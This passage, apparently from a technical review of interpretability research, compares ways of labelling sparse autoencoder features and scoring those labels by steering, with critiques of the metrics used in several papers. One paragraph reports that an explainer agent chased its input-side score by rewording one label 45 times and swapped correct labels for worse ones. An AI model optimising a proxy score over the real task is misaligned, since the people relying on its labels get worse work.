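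Mixing the positive and negative texts also hides the direction of an effect. If amplifying a feature makes talk of war less likely, clamping it to a negative value may make such talk more likely. The label "war" would then fit some of the feature's texts better than it fits either distractor. The label would pass, but anyone who amplified the feature to get more text about war would get less. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not distinguish promoted concepts from suppressed ones. Testing the positive and negative texts separately would fix this, but it would require asking the judge a second question.

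They also acknowledge that the test is noisy. Steering harder does not seem to help. They repeated the test on 800 features with divergences of 0.5 and 1 and got similar results, but the text deteriorated. At a divergence of 1, one feature whose label mentions purchasing made the model write "purchase" repeatedly, and steering with the opposite sign made it write long runs of zeros and ones. If most failures had come from effects too faint to notice, doubling the divergence should have raised the accuracy, unless the damage to the text cancelled the gain.

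### Rating how often the concept appears

A choice test doesn't measure how reliably steering produces the concept. A feature could win its comparison because two of its 12 texts mention epidemics and none of the others do. Someone who wants to steer with the feature would rather know how many of its texts mention epidemics. Rating tests measure this by having the judge decide whether each steered text expresses the concept.

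Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, proposed a widely applicable version as one of four scores for a label. The other three are input-side. Clarity measures whether texts that a model writes from the label activate the feature more than ordinary text does. Responsiveness measures whether ordinary texts that express the concept activate the feature more than texts that do not, and purity measures whether the strongest activations are confined to such texts. The output-side score is called faithfulness:

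$$F = \frac{\max\big(\max_k R_k - R_0,\; 0\big)}{1 - R_0}$$

Here $R_k$ is the share of continuations that express the concept when the experimenter multiplies the feature's activity by factor $k$, and $R_0$ is the share when the experimenter sets the feature to zero. The score is the largest gain over $R_0$ at any factor, as a fraction of the largest gain possible. It is 1 if the concept appears in every continuation at some factor, and 0 if no factor makes the concept more common than setting the feature to zero does.

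To compute the score, Puri and colleagues take 50 passages of ordinary text and have the model continue each for 30 tokens at factors of −50, −10, −1, 0, 1, 10 and 50. GPT-4o mini then rates only the continuations, so a mention of the concept in the original passage doesn't by itself raise the rating. It gives 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly or vaguely present and 2 if it is clearly present.

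One feature in Gemma 2 2B promotes words related to trouble. The counts in this example are invented. With the feature set to zero, 1 of the 50 continuations mentions trouble, so $R_0 = 0.02$. The count is 6 at factor 1 and 15 at factor 10, then falls to 8 at factor 50 because much of the text has become unreadable. None of the negative factors produces more than 1. The highest share is 15/50 = 0.30, so the score is (0.30 − 0.02)/0.98, or about 0.29.

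The denominator raises the scores of concepts that are common anyway. If a feature were labeled "people" and half of the continuations mentioned people with the feature removed, a rise to 65% would give a score of 0.15/0.50 = 0.30. The trouble feature scored slightly less for a gain almost twice as large. Most concepts are rare in ordinary text, so $R_0$ is usually close to zero and the score is close to the best share.

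Activation-based labels had an average faithfulness of about 0.17 for SAE features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and about 0.01 for individual neurons in the same model. Taken at face value, these scores mean that even with the most favourable factor, the labelled concept appeared in only about one in six continuations for SAE features, and hardly ever for neurons.

The two averages come from different interventions, however. For SAE features, Puri and colleagues multiply the highest activity they observed on ordinary text, so a factor of 1 already sets the feature to that maximum. For neurons, they multiply the neuron's activity on the current token, so a factor of 1 changes nothing, and even a factor of 50 does little when the neuron is almost inactive. Neurons may well be worse for steering, as the GPT-2 swapping experiments of Huang and colleagues also suggest, but the ratio of 17 to 1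 exaggerates the evidence for this. Steering both to the same KL divergence would have made the comparison fairer.

### Better labels for inputs, no better for outputs

Puri and colleagues also varied the explainer model, which writes the labels, and its prompt. Increasing the number of worked examples in the prompt from 0 to 20 raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61 and responsiveness from 0.76 to 0.81. Faithfulness stayed between 0.16 and 0.19, with no trend. Giving the explainer 50 activating passages instead of 5 raised clarity from 0.56 to 0.60 and left faithfulness at 0.17. Faithfulness rose from 0.10 with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters to 0.17 with one of 8 billion. GPT-4o's labels scored no higher on faithfulness than the larger Llama model's, but they scored 0.11 higher on clarity.

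One would expect this if the activating passages don't show what the feature adds to the output. The smallest Llama model scored worse because it often failed to produce a usable label.

This evidence is harder to interpret because Puri and colleagues run the faithfulness test, which is resource-intensive, only on features whose labels score at least 0.5 on both clarity and responsiveness. With better labels, more features qualify for the test. If the added features are harder to steer, they could hold down the average even as the labels of the original features improve. It is unclear from the paper how much this matters. The same labels have an average faithfulness of 0.17 in one comparison and 0.21 in another, with identical input-side scores. The difference may come from how each comparison treats the excluded features.

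The restriction also excludes the features for which an output-side test is most useful. EleutherAI's label "promotes gendered pronouns", for example, could fail the clarity test and never be tested for faithfulness. The threshold is adjustable, and anyone studying such features would want to remove it.

A label's wording also affects its score. For the trouble feature, one activation-based label was "trouble", taken from the words that distinguished the activating passages. A language model wrote another, 'Activation of "into" and "trouble" indicating situations leading to problem'. The short label had the higher faithfulness, although both came from activating text. The longer label describes tokens and activations, so it is awkward to apply to a passage about something else, and a judge that follows it strictly will reject passages that are plainly about trouble. Some labels may have low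 faithfulness only because they are badly phrased for this kind of test.

### What taking the best strength does to a score

Faithfulness uses only the most successful of several factors. This is reasonable because features differ in how strongly they must be steered, but the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. Suppose that steering has no effect and the concept appears in 10% of continuations whatever the factor. With 50 independent continuations per factor, the highest of the seven shares would on average exceed $R_0$ by about 6 percentage points, giving a score of about 0.06.

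For a concept that appears in 1% of continuations, the same calculation gives about 0.02. The neurons' average was lower than that, so it is not evidence of any effect. Using the same 50 passages at every factor probably reduces the noise somewhat. A simple remedy would be to choose the factor on half of the passages and compute the score on the other half. Scoring shuffled labels would also help, since the same selection would raise their scores, as would any tendency of the judge to see concepts that aren't there.

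The formula does not penalise damage to the text. If factor 50 made the model write "trouble" 30 times in a row, the judge could rate every continuation as clearly expressing the concept, and the feature would score 1. Claude wrote nonsense under extreme clamping, which suggests that factor 50 could be high enough to cause this. Puri and colleagues list the lack of a check for grammar and sense among their limitations, and note that changing the judge's instructions might add one. Such repetition is acceptable evidence for someone testing whether a label names the effect, but a failure for someone who wants a usable model.

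The score can also barely detect suppression, as they acknowledge. Gains below zero count as zero, and there is seldom anything to suppress. If a concept normally turns up in 1% of continuations, 50 continuations will contain no instance of it about 60% of the time, and a feature that eliminated the concept would change nothing the judge could see. The negative factors partly solve this, because reversing a feature that suppresses a concept may promote it. But neither the score nor the choice test would distinguish that feature from one that promotes the concept when amplified. To measure suppression properly, an experimenter would need prompts that normally elicit the concept, such as a request for a news report on an epidemic.

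The judge's ratings may also be unreliable. Puri and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o on ordinary passages. The two models agreed on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept and 79% of those it rated as clearly expressing it, but only 45% of those it rated as partly expressing it. Mild steering is likely to produce many such borderline cases. The instructions call for the lower rating when in doubt, which reduces false positives but often leaves weak effects unrecorded. Comparing the two models also can't reveal mistakes they share.

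### How later papers use ratings

Three later papers differ widely in design. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) write labels in a structured notation and reuse the faithfulness score to compare them with labels in ordinary English. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) train SAEs with a penalty on large weights and ask whether the resulting features steer better. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask the same about SAEs that encode the average activity over a stretch of text instead of the activity at single tokens.

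| Study | Text per feature and strength | Strengths | What the judge reports | Result for a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues | 50 continuations of 30 tokens | −50 to 50 times a reference activity | Concept absent, partial or clear | Best strength |
| Boggust and colleagues | 10 continuations of 30 tokens | 0, 1, 10 and 100 times | Whether the text matches the label | Best strength |
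| Jedryszek and Crook | Continuations of 3 prompts | One coefficient, 5 | Change from unsteered text, 1 to 5 | Share rated 4 or 5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to 32 tokens after a 192-token prompt | 1 to 10, or up to 50 if nothing changes | Change towards the concept and coherence, each 0 to 100 | Best strength |

Even papers that use the same formula can't be compared directly. Boggust and colleagues report average faithfulness between 0.28 and 0.52, depending on the model and the kind of label. For SAE features of the same family in Gemma 2 2B, plain-English labels averaged up to 0.49, more than twice what Puri and colleagues found. The two teams tested different layers and used different prompts to write the labels, which could explain some of the gap. Boggust and colleagues also steer with factors up to 100 instead of 50, which may make the model repeat the promoted word. They use only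 ten continuations, so chance raises the score at the best strength more. In the earlier example, where steering does nothing and the concept appears in 10% of texts, their settings would give a score of about 0.11 instead of 0.06, a difference too small to explain the whole gap.

The standard deviations of these scores, between 0.40 and 0.46, are large for scores that must lie between 0 and 1. Where the average was 0.49, the standard deviation was 0.46. The highest possible standard deviation with that average is 0.50, and a value close to it requires most scores to be near 0 or 1. So at the best strength, the concept appeared in almost every continuation for many features and hardly at all for many others, and few features scored near the average.

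GPT-4o mini both writes the labels and judges them. Boggust and colleagues repeated their input-side tests with GPT-4o in both roles and found the same pattern, but they left faithfulness out of that comparison. Their overall conclusion that structured labels match plain-English ones rests on the input-side scores. On faithfulness, the structured labels averaged 0.11 to 0.15 below the best plain-English ones. This could be because the notation specifies exact words and their contexts, so it describes triggers precisely but is a strict standard for text that a steered model writes.

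Jedryszek and Crook have GPT-5.1 compare steered and unsteered text and rate the change on a scale where 3 means no difference in how the text relates to the concept. Comparing the two texts directly is sensible, and ratings of 1 and 2 can record movement away from the concept, but for their main result they count only ratings of 4 or 5 as success. For an ordinary SAE trained on Pythia 70M, a very small model, 57 of 900 steered texts (6.3%) succeeded. With the weight penalty, 72 of 555 (13.0%) did.

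The second total is smaller because the explainer produced valid labels for only 185 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE, against all 300 from the ordinary one. Jedryszek and Crook say that the improvement applies only to features with valid labels. If features without valid labels counted as failures, the success rate would be 72 out of 900, or 8.0%, and the difference from 6.3% could easily be chance. The 8.0% rate is more relevant to judging the whole dictionary, while the rate for labelled features is more relevant to someone choosing a feature by its label, who would never pick an unlabelled one.

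Both rates are low, and it is hard to say why because Jedryszek and Crook used a single steering strength. They chose it after a search over settings, but an accurate label would still count as a failure if its feature needed stronger steering. Some successes may also be false, because the model samples its words at random. Two unsteered continuations would also differ, and the judge might occasionally rate one as closer to the concept. Rating some unsteered pairs would show how much of the 6.3% is noise.

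Each label also had an input-side score, based on how well a model could use it to predict the feature's activity. The rank correlation between this score and steering success was 0.060 for the ordinary SAE and 0.144 for the penalised one. Jedryszek and Crook take the increase as a sign that the penalty brings a feature's meaning and its effect closer together. Even the higher correlation is small. Squaring it shows that the ranking by input-side score accounts for about 2% of the variation in the ranking by success. The reported p-values also fit a calculation that treats the three texts from each feature as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The result shows that input-side scores were of little practical help in this model, but it doesn't prove that they are uninformative about steering, because a success rate this low limits how high the correlation could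 be.

Wang and colleagues' test is the only one of these that scores coherence. Their judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, gives a concept rating $C$, where 50 means no change and 100 means that the concept dominates the text. It also gives a coherence rating $H$, where 100 means that steering did no damage. The combined score is

$$s = C\left(0.7 + 0.3\,\frac{H}{100}\right)$$

An unchanged text scores 50. The penalty for incoherence is mild, removing at most 30% of the score. A text dominated by the concept but otherwise unusable ($C = 100$, $H = 0$) scores 70, while a text that moves clearly towards the concept with slight damage ($C = 75$, $H = 75$) scores 69.4. The first text scores slightly higher, although most people would prefer the second. Since each feature keeps its best score over all strengths, that score can come from a strength that ruins the text.

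Keeping only the best score also hides suppression, which the concept rating can record. A feature that pushes the text away from its labelled concept at high strength may leave it unchanged at strength 1, and so keep the neutral score of 50. An average over 1,000 features can therefore hide many that suppress the concept they are labelled with. The judge isn't told which kind of SAE a feature comes from, but it is told which text is steered, and this may bias it towards seeing the expected change. Presenting the two texts unlabelled and in random order would prevent this. The instructions do say that the label may be wrong and that the judge should not reward copied words, which is stricter than the choice test's advice to look for them.

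The SAEs trained on averages over stretches of text had the highest steering score. Wang and colleagues conclude that their features are better for guiding a model, but the labels may be part of the reason. For every SAE in the comparison, the explainer was told to describe whole passages of 128 tokens by topic, style or purpose, and not to look for a trigger word. These instructions suit features trained on stretches of text. A token-level feature that responds to one word and promotes another would get a label that misses both, and the judge would look for the wrong thing in its steered text. A low rating can mean that a feature steers badly or that its label is wrong, and comparing one SAE with another can't show which. A test that could would keep the feature and the steered text fixed and change only the label.

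## Labels written from a feature's effects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues gathered several labels for each feature, each based on different evidence, and put them all through the choice test. One label was based on text that activates the feature. The others were based on evidence about the output, either the tokens that the decoder direction points towards or the tokens whose scores change when the experimenter clamps the feature. The feature and the way of steering it stay the same, so a consistent difference in accuracy comes from the labels. Other researchers have since had a model steer the feature and describe what happens.

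### Reading tokens off the decoder direction

The vocabulary projection treats the decoder direction as if it were the vector leaving the model's last layer. The model would normalise such a vector and multiply it by the output matrix $W_U$, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues do the same to the decoder direction:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

The result $w$ has one score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose a model's vectors had only two entries and the trade-war feature wrote in the direction (0.7, 0.1). Normalising rescales this to (1.4, 0.2). If the row for "war" in the output matrix were (2, 1), that token would score 1.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.0. A row of (−1, 2) for "market" would give −1.0. So the projection would list "war" as promoted and "market" as suppressed.

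The explainer model, GPT-4o mini, receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and names the theme that the most relevant ones share. Its instructions omit that the feature promotes some of these tokens and suppresses others, so the label may name a theme that the feature makes less likely. The choice test would miss this error because it mixes texts from positive and negative steering.

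Alternatives are to project the encoder direction instead of the decoder direction, or to replace the output matrix with the embedding matrix, which turns input tokens into vectors. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried all four pairings on a small sample. For 64 Llama 3.1 8B features, the decoder direction with the output matrix scored 0.27, and the other pairings scored between 0.14 and 0.20. For 24 GPT-2 features, it scored 0.29, against 0.21 to 0.25 for the others. In a second round with 700 features, the output matrix scored higher than the embedding matrix in all three models, with 0.41 against 0.37 in Gemma 2 2B, for example.

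Most of these margins are within sampling error, but there are other reasons for the choice. The feature adds its decoder direction to the residual stream, and the output matrix converts the final stream into logits. The encoder direction is also shaped by training the SAE not to activate a feature in response to its neighbours. In the earlier example with two overlapping features, the first one's encoder direction was (1, −0.75). Projecting it would show tokens along the second axis as suppressed, although the feature adds nothing along that axis.

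These scores come from an input-side test. Given the label, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passes if the first five activate it more on average. The pairing of the encoder direction with the embedding matrix did not do best, which is surprising because both concern the model's input. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report no comparison of the four pairings on the choice test.

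### Listing the tokens that move

The projection follows only the direct path from the feature to the output and ignores everything that later layers do with it. The second method, token change, includes those layers. The experimenters take 32 random passages of 32 tokens each and run the model on them twice, once normally and once with the feature clamped to a high value. For each token $t$ in the vocabulary, they average the change in its logit, which is its score before the model converts scores into probabilities:

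$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\big(\ell'_t(p) - \ell_t(p)\big)$$

Here $\ell_t(p)$ and $\ell'_t(p)$ are the logits at position $p$ without and with clamping, and $N = 1{,}024$ is the number of positions. The explainer receives the 20 tokens at each end of the ranking.

Paulo and colleagues also list the tokens that steering promotes, but they rank them by the rise in probability, and only at the end of passages where the feature is active. Both differences matter. If the other logits barely move, raising an unlikely token's logit by 4.6 makes it about 100 times as likely, whether its probability started at 1 in 100 million or 1 in 1,000. Only the second token is likely to appear in steered text, but a ranking by logit increase places the two equally. Lists ranked this way can therefore contain many irrelevant tokens. For one feature in layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, the token-change label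 mentions weeks and weekends, then programming or markup elements, while the projection label mentions only units of time and scheduling.

Averaging over random passages also hides effects that depend on context. If the trade-war feature promoted "war" only after words like "trade" and "bidding", the effect would appear at hardly any of the 1,024 positions. It would be much more likely to appear in passages that activate the feature.

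Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the two methods often produce similar labels, so the direct path seems to account for much of the effect for many features.

### Steering the model and describing the result

A model can also write a label from steered text. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent with Claude Haiku 4.5 that could do this. It looks at activating passages and promoted tokens, forms a hypothesis, and writes sentences to test it. It can then steer the model, score its label and revise it. The researchers checked 50 delphi labels for features in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and they included steering because 7 of those labels described input patterns although the features seemed to be about the next token.

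The agent rarely steered and worked on its input-side scores instead. In one run it reworded its label 45 times in a row to try to gain two points, and did no further investigation. In several others it found a correct label partway through and then replaced it with a worse one. On 27 features its labels averaged 81.6% over three input-side scores, and delphi's averaged 83.8%. These results are weak evidence about how useful steered text is for writing labels. A fairer trial would give the agent an output-side score to improve.

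Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, skip the reading step and train a model to put an injected feature into words. They give Gemma 3 a fixed prompt asking for an explanation and add the decoder direction to the vectors of some of the prompt's tokens:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

The factor $\bar{n}$ is the average length of those vectors, and $\alpha$ is normally 0.2, so the injected vector is a fifth of that length. Training freezes the layers up to the injection point and updates the later ones on up to 48,000 pairs of features and labels. After training, the model can label a new feature from its decoder direction alone. *SAEExplainer* uses a similar injection but adds rounds of training on preferences between labels.

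For features in layer 16 of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, a judge found that the new label agreed with the existing one in 52.3% of 1,000 cases, compared with 1.6% without the training. When Meng and colleagues injected a feature for love and enthusiasm together with one for coffee, the model wrote "love of coffee". This suggests that the model uses the meaning of the vectors and doesn't just recall labels from training.

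But the labels used for training and checking were all activation-based. Given the trade-war feature, a perfectly trained model would presumably answer "competitive business news". So the method trains a model to describe what activates a feature, given the vector that causes the feature's effect. The agreement rate shows that a decoder direction carries a lot of information about the feature's inputs, but not whether the labels predict the effects of steering, which Meng and colleagues did not test. One could train the same model on output-centric labels instead.

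### Which labels predict the effect

The table gives the percentage of labels that passed the choice test, where guessing would give 33.3%. The 95% confidence intervals are between about ±2 and ±3 points. "Combined" means the explainer wrote one label from all three kinds of evidence, and "joined" means the experimenters put the three labels one after another. The figures come from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, and many of them also appear in *Output-based feature description evaluation on Gemma-2 Residual SAE features* and companion listings on the benchmark site Wizwand.

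| Features | Activation-based | Projection | Token change | Combined | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP layers | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 | 71.2 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP layers | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 | 51.6 | 55.5 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 | 47.2 | 46.9 |
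| GPT-2 small, MLP layers | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 37.1 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 | 41.8 | 44.6 |

In Gemma's residual stream, both kinds of output-centric label did clearly better than activation-based ones. After correction for lucky guesses, the judge recognised about 35% of projection labels and 24% of activation-based labels. The gap is similar for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Output-centric labels still lead there, 45.8 to 39.0, when the activation-based labels come from a stronger method, in which the explainer writes several candidates and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activity.

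But the advantage disappears in GPT-2's residual stream. In Llama's MLP layers, the projection does no better than activating text, and token change's lead of 3.5 points could be chance. In Llama's residual stream, the projection does more than seven points worse than activation-based labels, for which Wizwand lists 71.8%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' own results therefore don't support their claim that output-centric labels do better on the output side for all models and feature types.

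It isn't clear why Llama differs. Its activation-based labels did very well on the choice test, but only 30.3% passed the input-side test. The low score is more likely due to the SAE, which keeps only the strongest features on each token. A sentence on the right subject can therefore leave the feature at exactly zero, and a feature that is inactive on all ten sentences fails. So the results probably don't show that labels written from activating text predict a feature's effects better than its activity. A neuron is almost never at exactly zero, so even a useless label would pass about half the time, which makes the 71.2% that projection labels scored on Llama's neurons less impressive than it looks.

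On the input-side test, activating text was the best single source of labels in every case. The margin was modest in Gemma's residual stream, where 56.6% of activation-based labels passed, compared with 50.1% of projection labels. In GPT-2's MLP layers, the figures were 39.7% and 6.3%. The paper's suggestion that output-centric labels can often replace activation-based ones therefore holds for some SAEs but fails badly for others.

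Puri and colleagues also found an advantage for the projection. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, projection labels had an average faithfulness of 0.29, compared with 0.21 for each of three kinds of activation-based label. This agrees with the choice test's result on the same model, although Puri and colleagues used ratings instead of choices. Projection labels scored lower on clarity, at 0.38 compared with 0.57 for the best activation-based labels.

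The size of the gap is less certain. Puri and colleagues kept only labels that passed their thresholds on clarity and responsiveness, so they tested each kind of label on a different set of features. A label made from promoted tokens passes these input-side thresholds mainly when the feature activates on the same concept it promotes, and such features may be easier to steer. This selection could explain part of the difference between 0.29 and 0.21. Layer 20 is also fairly late in a 26-layer model, which favours the projection.

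### Combining the evidence

Labels that used all three sources did best in Gemma's residual stream. On the choice test, the joined labels passed 66.9% of the time, about ten points more than the best single source, and the combined labels passed 64.9%. On the input-side test, the combined labels passed 66.6% of the time, ten points more than activation-based labels, while the joined labels passed only 57.7%. The combined labels are therefore better for someone who wants one label for both purposes. The graduate students who rated Gemma labels by hand also preferred the combined ones for both purposes.

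Joined labels may do better only because the judge gets three descriptions and needs just one to fit. The judge recognised the three separate labels about 24%, 35% and 32% of the time. If the three succeeded independently, at least one would be good enough for 66% of features. If their successes overlapped as much as possible, the figure would be 35%. The joined labels correspond to about 50%, so extra attempts could account for the whole gain. Joining three activation-based labels written from different passages would show how much extra attempts help on their own.

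Gains elsewhere were smaller. For the Llama neurons and GPT-2's MLP layers, the projection alone did at least as well as any label written from all three sources. Some pairs of sources also gave odd results. In Gemma's residual stream, labels written from activating text and the projection scored 52.0%, less than the projection alone, while labels written from activating text and token change scored 61.9%. In Llama's residual stream, the two pairs scored about the same. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that output-centric and combined labels are sensitive to the wording of the explainer's prompt, which may be the whole explanation. They also had a model summarise the three labels into one, and the summaries did worse than the other combinations in every case.

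Combined labels now appear in everyday tools such as Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, which shows two labels for one feature of Gemma 2 9B. One explainer, given text that activates the feature, wrote that it marks instances of the word "ultimate". Another, whose method seems to also include the tokens the feature promotes, wrote "ultimate followed by a noun". The second label gives more information about what comes next, although a careful reader of the activating passages could have written it too.

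### How often the two sides differ

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared activation-based and projection labels by hand for 100 Gemma features, half from the residual stream and half from MLP layers.

The activation-based label and the projection label were similar in 41% of cases. In another 23%, classed as composition, the two labels covered different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature's activation-based label was about political events and milestones, and its projection label was about days, weeks and months. A further 23% were abstractions, where the tokens the feature promoted suggested a broader concept than the text that activated it. In the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation.

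With 100 features, each of these shares could be off by up to ten points. The sample also excludes labels that failed the input-side test or the choice test, which removes many of the features whose activation-based label gives no useful information about the output. Agreement across the whole dictionary is therefore probably lower than 41%.

Some of the unrelated pairs may come from bad labels. One feature had an activation-based label about notable locations, organisations and events. Its projection label covered self-reflection, purpose, generalisation, and themes in literature or philosophy, while its token-change label included the term "general". The explainer seems to have taken a list full of forms of one word and made up a theme to connect them.

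### What the labels cost

Activation-based labels require running the model over a lot of text, but a single run covers every feature. The projection needs no text. For all the MLP neurons of Gemma 2 2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that activation-based labels take $3.9 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations, using 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens, and that the projection takes $2.8 \times 10^{14}$, about 140 times fewer.

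Their estimate for token change, $9.9 \times 10^{13}$ operations, is lower still, but it can't cover a whole model. That many operations would process only about 8,000 tokens, enough for one feature if the 32 passages are 128 tokens long and the model processes them with and without clamping. Every other feature needs its own clamped run. Gemma 2 2B has about 240,000 MLP neurons, so even with 32-token passages the clamped runs would cover some 245 million tokens, compared with 3.2 million for the activation-based labels in the estimate. Starting each run at the clamped layer would save perhaps half of the work. Token change therefore takes very little compute to label one feature, but more than activating text does to label a whole dictionary, unless the activation-based labels draw on hundreds of millions of tokens.

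Agents are far more expensive than any of these. Parkhamchuk and Payne spent between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At that rate, a million features would cost at least $390,000, compared with about $200 for the activation-based labels of Paulo and colleagues.

### Activating "dead" features

Some SAE features are never active on the text that researchers run through the model. These "dead" features make up up to 29% of the dictionary in some Gemma 2 SAEs. They can't be labeled from their activations, but they still have a decoder direction, so the output-centric methods work on them.

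Gur-Arieh and colleagues used those methods to look for text that would activate 1,850 features listed as dead on Neuronpedia. For each feature, Gemini wrote 150 sentences from the output-centric labels, and the researchers made another 1,450 short sequences by randomly combining tokens from the projection and token-change lists. They counted a feature as revived if any of these 1,600 prompts activated it. They report reviving 62% of the residual-stream features (491) and 9.1% of the MLP features (85). The 62% figure is doubtful because they describe the sample as evenly divided between the two types, in which case 491 features would be 53%.

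The result shows that "dead" features are often just rare. A sample of a few million tokens, like the one in the cost estimate, would usually miss a feature that is active once in 50 million. The result is weaker evidence that the output-centric labels were right. In 423 of the 576 successes, the prompt that worked was a single token after the marker that opens every text, a context that hardly ever occurs in ordinary writing. With so many attempts, random tokens might have activated many of the same features. The experiment had no control for this, but trying each feature on prompts made for a different feature would provide one.

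The 70 features that responded to one of Gemini's sentences are more persuasive examples. One of them, in layer 23, had the projection label "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics". A line about player agency, choices and branching narratives activated it. When the experimenters amplified it, the model wrote about game tutorials, a night of bowling and playing FIFA 22. The label came from the decoder direction alone, yet it fit both the text that activated the feature and the text the model wrote under amplification.

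### Effects that no token names

All the token-based methods assume that a feature's effect is to make certain words more likely. A feature that tracks position in a text, or one that makes sentences longer, would give the explainer a list of words with no common theme. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also found that projection labels do worse on the choice test in early layers and improve with depth, as one would expect if later layers transform the vector before it reaches the output. SAEVerbalizer has the opposite pattern. With 12,000 training pairs, its agreement with existing labels fell from 48.1% at layer 16 of the 27-billion-parameter model to 24.5% at layer 53, perhaps because fewer layers remain to turn the vector into words. But each layer has its own SAE, so differences between the SAEs may explain some of the fall.

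Vision models have no vocabulary to project onto. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, show the effect as a picture instead. The models they study divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a vector, and an SAE splits those vectors into features. To steer a feature, they multiply its activity $z$ by a factor $\gamma$ while keeping the rest of the vector:

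$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,z\,d_i$$

The method changes only the patches that carry most of the feature's activity, and a separate decoder then turns the edited vectors back into an image. The explanation is a set of these reconstructions, with the feature reduced and amplified. One bird feature was active on pale tail feathers, but judging from the photographs that activated it, it could equally have represented the pose of the tail or birds in flight. Amplifying the feature turned the tail white without changing the pose.

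Gu and colleagues tested whether such pictures help a judge, GPT-5.6-Terra, decide which of two similar photographs activates the feature more. They used 1,000 features with five pairs each, for four image collections and two vision models. When the judge already had examples of high and low activity, adding the reconstructions raised its accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of the eight settings and lowered it by 0.7 in the eighth. Adding the low-activity examples to the high-activity ones had helped about five times as much on average, so contrast between inputs helped more than steering did.

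This test uses a feature's inputs to judge evidence about its outputs, so it would undervalue reconstructions of any feature whose effect differs from its trigger. The reconstructions also contain errors. When Gu and colleagues checked how the steered feature responded, it had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The figure was 87.0% for features of the vector that summarises the whole image, which they steered through a combination of patch features.

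The judge did worst when it had only a written description, even though the same model had produced it from the high-activity images. It was more accurate with the images themselves in every setting, by up to 5.9 points. The description evidently left out some of what the model could use in the images. Labels for language features may lose information in the same way, and printing a few samples of steered text beside each label would be an easy way to keep some of it.

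## Features that are easier to describe by their outputs than by their inputs

Paulo and colleagues call the reputation feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B an output feature, meaning that its effect on the model's output is easy to explain in natural language. They found no simple description of the passages that activate it. Its detection score was only 0.6, while three quarters of the features scored at least 0.63 in their tests on SAEs of the same size for this model.

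### Describing a prediction by the text that led to it

The reputation feature is active where the model predicts that a word about reputation will come next. For example, it might activate at the end of "After the scandal, the minister tried to restore his", "One bad review can ruin a restaurant's" and "The firm has spent years protecting its". The explainer would receive these passages with "his", "'s" and "its" marked, but those words and endings also occur in many passages where the feature is inactive. The passages have unrelated topics but share a likely continuation, which the explainer can identify only by repeating the work that Gemma's earlier layers did to predict it.

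An accurate input label is still possible, such as "places where a word for reputation is likely to follow", but a judge would struggle to apply it, as with EleutherAI's pronoun label. Seeing the whole passage might mislead the judge, because Gemma computes the activation from the preceding words alone. If the passage says the firm is protecting its customers, the judge will probably answer that the feature is inactive, although it was active on "its".

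Paulo and colleagues expect this problem to grow as models become more capable. Suppose a feature promotes "impossible" at the end of mathematics problems that have no solution. The explainer would have to solve the problems to see what the passages have in common, but anyone could spot the word in steered text. They also argue that someone who wants to steer a model needs causal evidence, which earlier work suggests is more reliable than correlations when the kind of text changes. However, the effects of steering can also vary with the prompt, which weakens this argument.

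### The correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores

If many features were like this one, features with poor input-side scores would tend to have good output-side scores. Paulo and colleagues compared fuzzing scores (input-side) with intervention scores (output-side) at layer 32 and found a slight negative correlation. They conclude that features with low fuzzing scores are, on average, easier to explain by their effects than features with high fuzzing scores.

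However, the fuzzing scores are for activation-based labels, and the intervention scores are for output-centric labels. So a feature with a low fuzzing score and a high intervention score has one label that did badly on inputs and a different label that did well on outputs.

Later papers have described the result more loosely. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* cites it as a negative correlation between explanations of features and their causal role. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a correlation involving several input-side scores, although the published comparison uses only fuzzing. A negative correlation between two scores for the same label would be much stranger, because it would mean that the better a label fits a feature's inputs, the worse it predicts the feature's effects. Jedryszek and Crook did use one label for both sides, and their correlations were slightly positive.

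The true relationship at layer 32 could be stronger than the measured correlation, since noise in either score pulls a correlation towards zero. But the relationship doesn't extend to every layer. In early layers, nearly all intervention scores are low, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. There is also little correlation in layer 41, the last one, and Paulo and colleagues say the reason is unclear. If the pattern came from features predicting the next word, one would expect it to be clear in that layer, which is right next to the output.

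### Scoring both roles with one list of tokens

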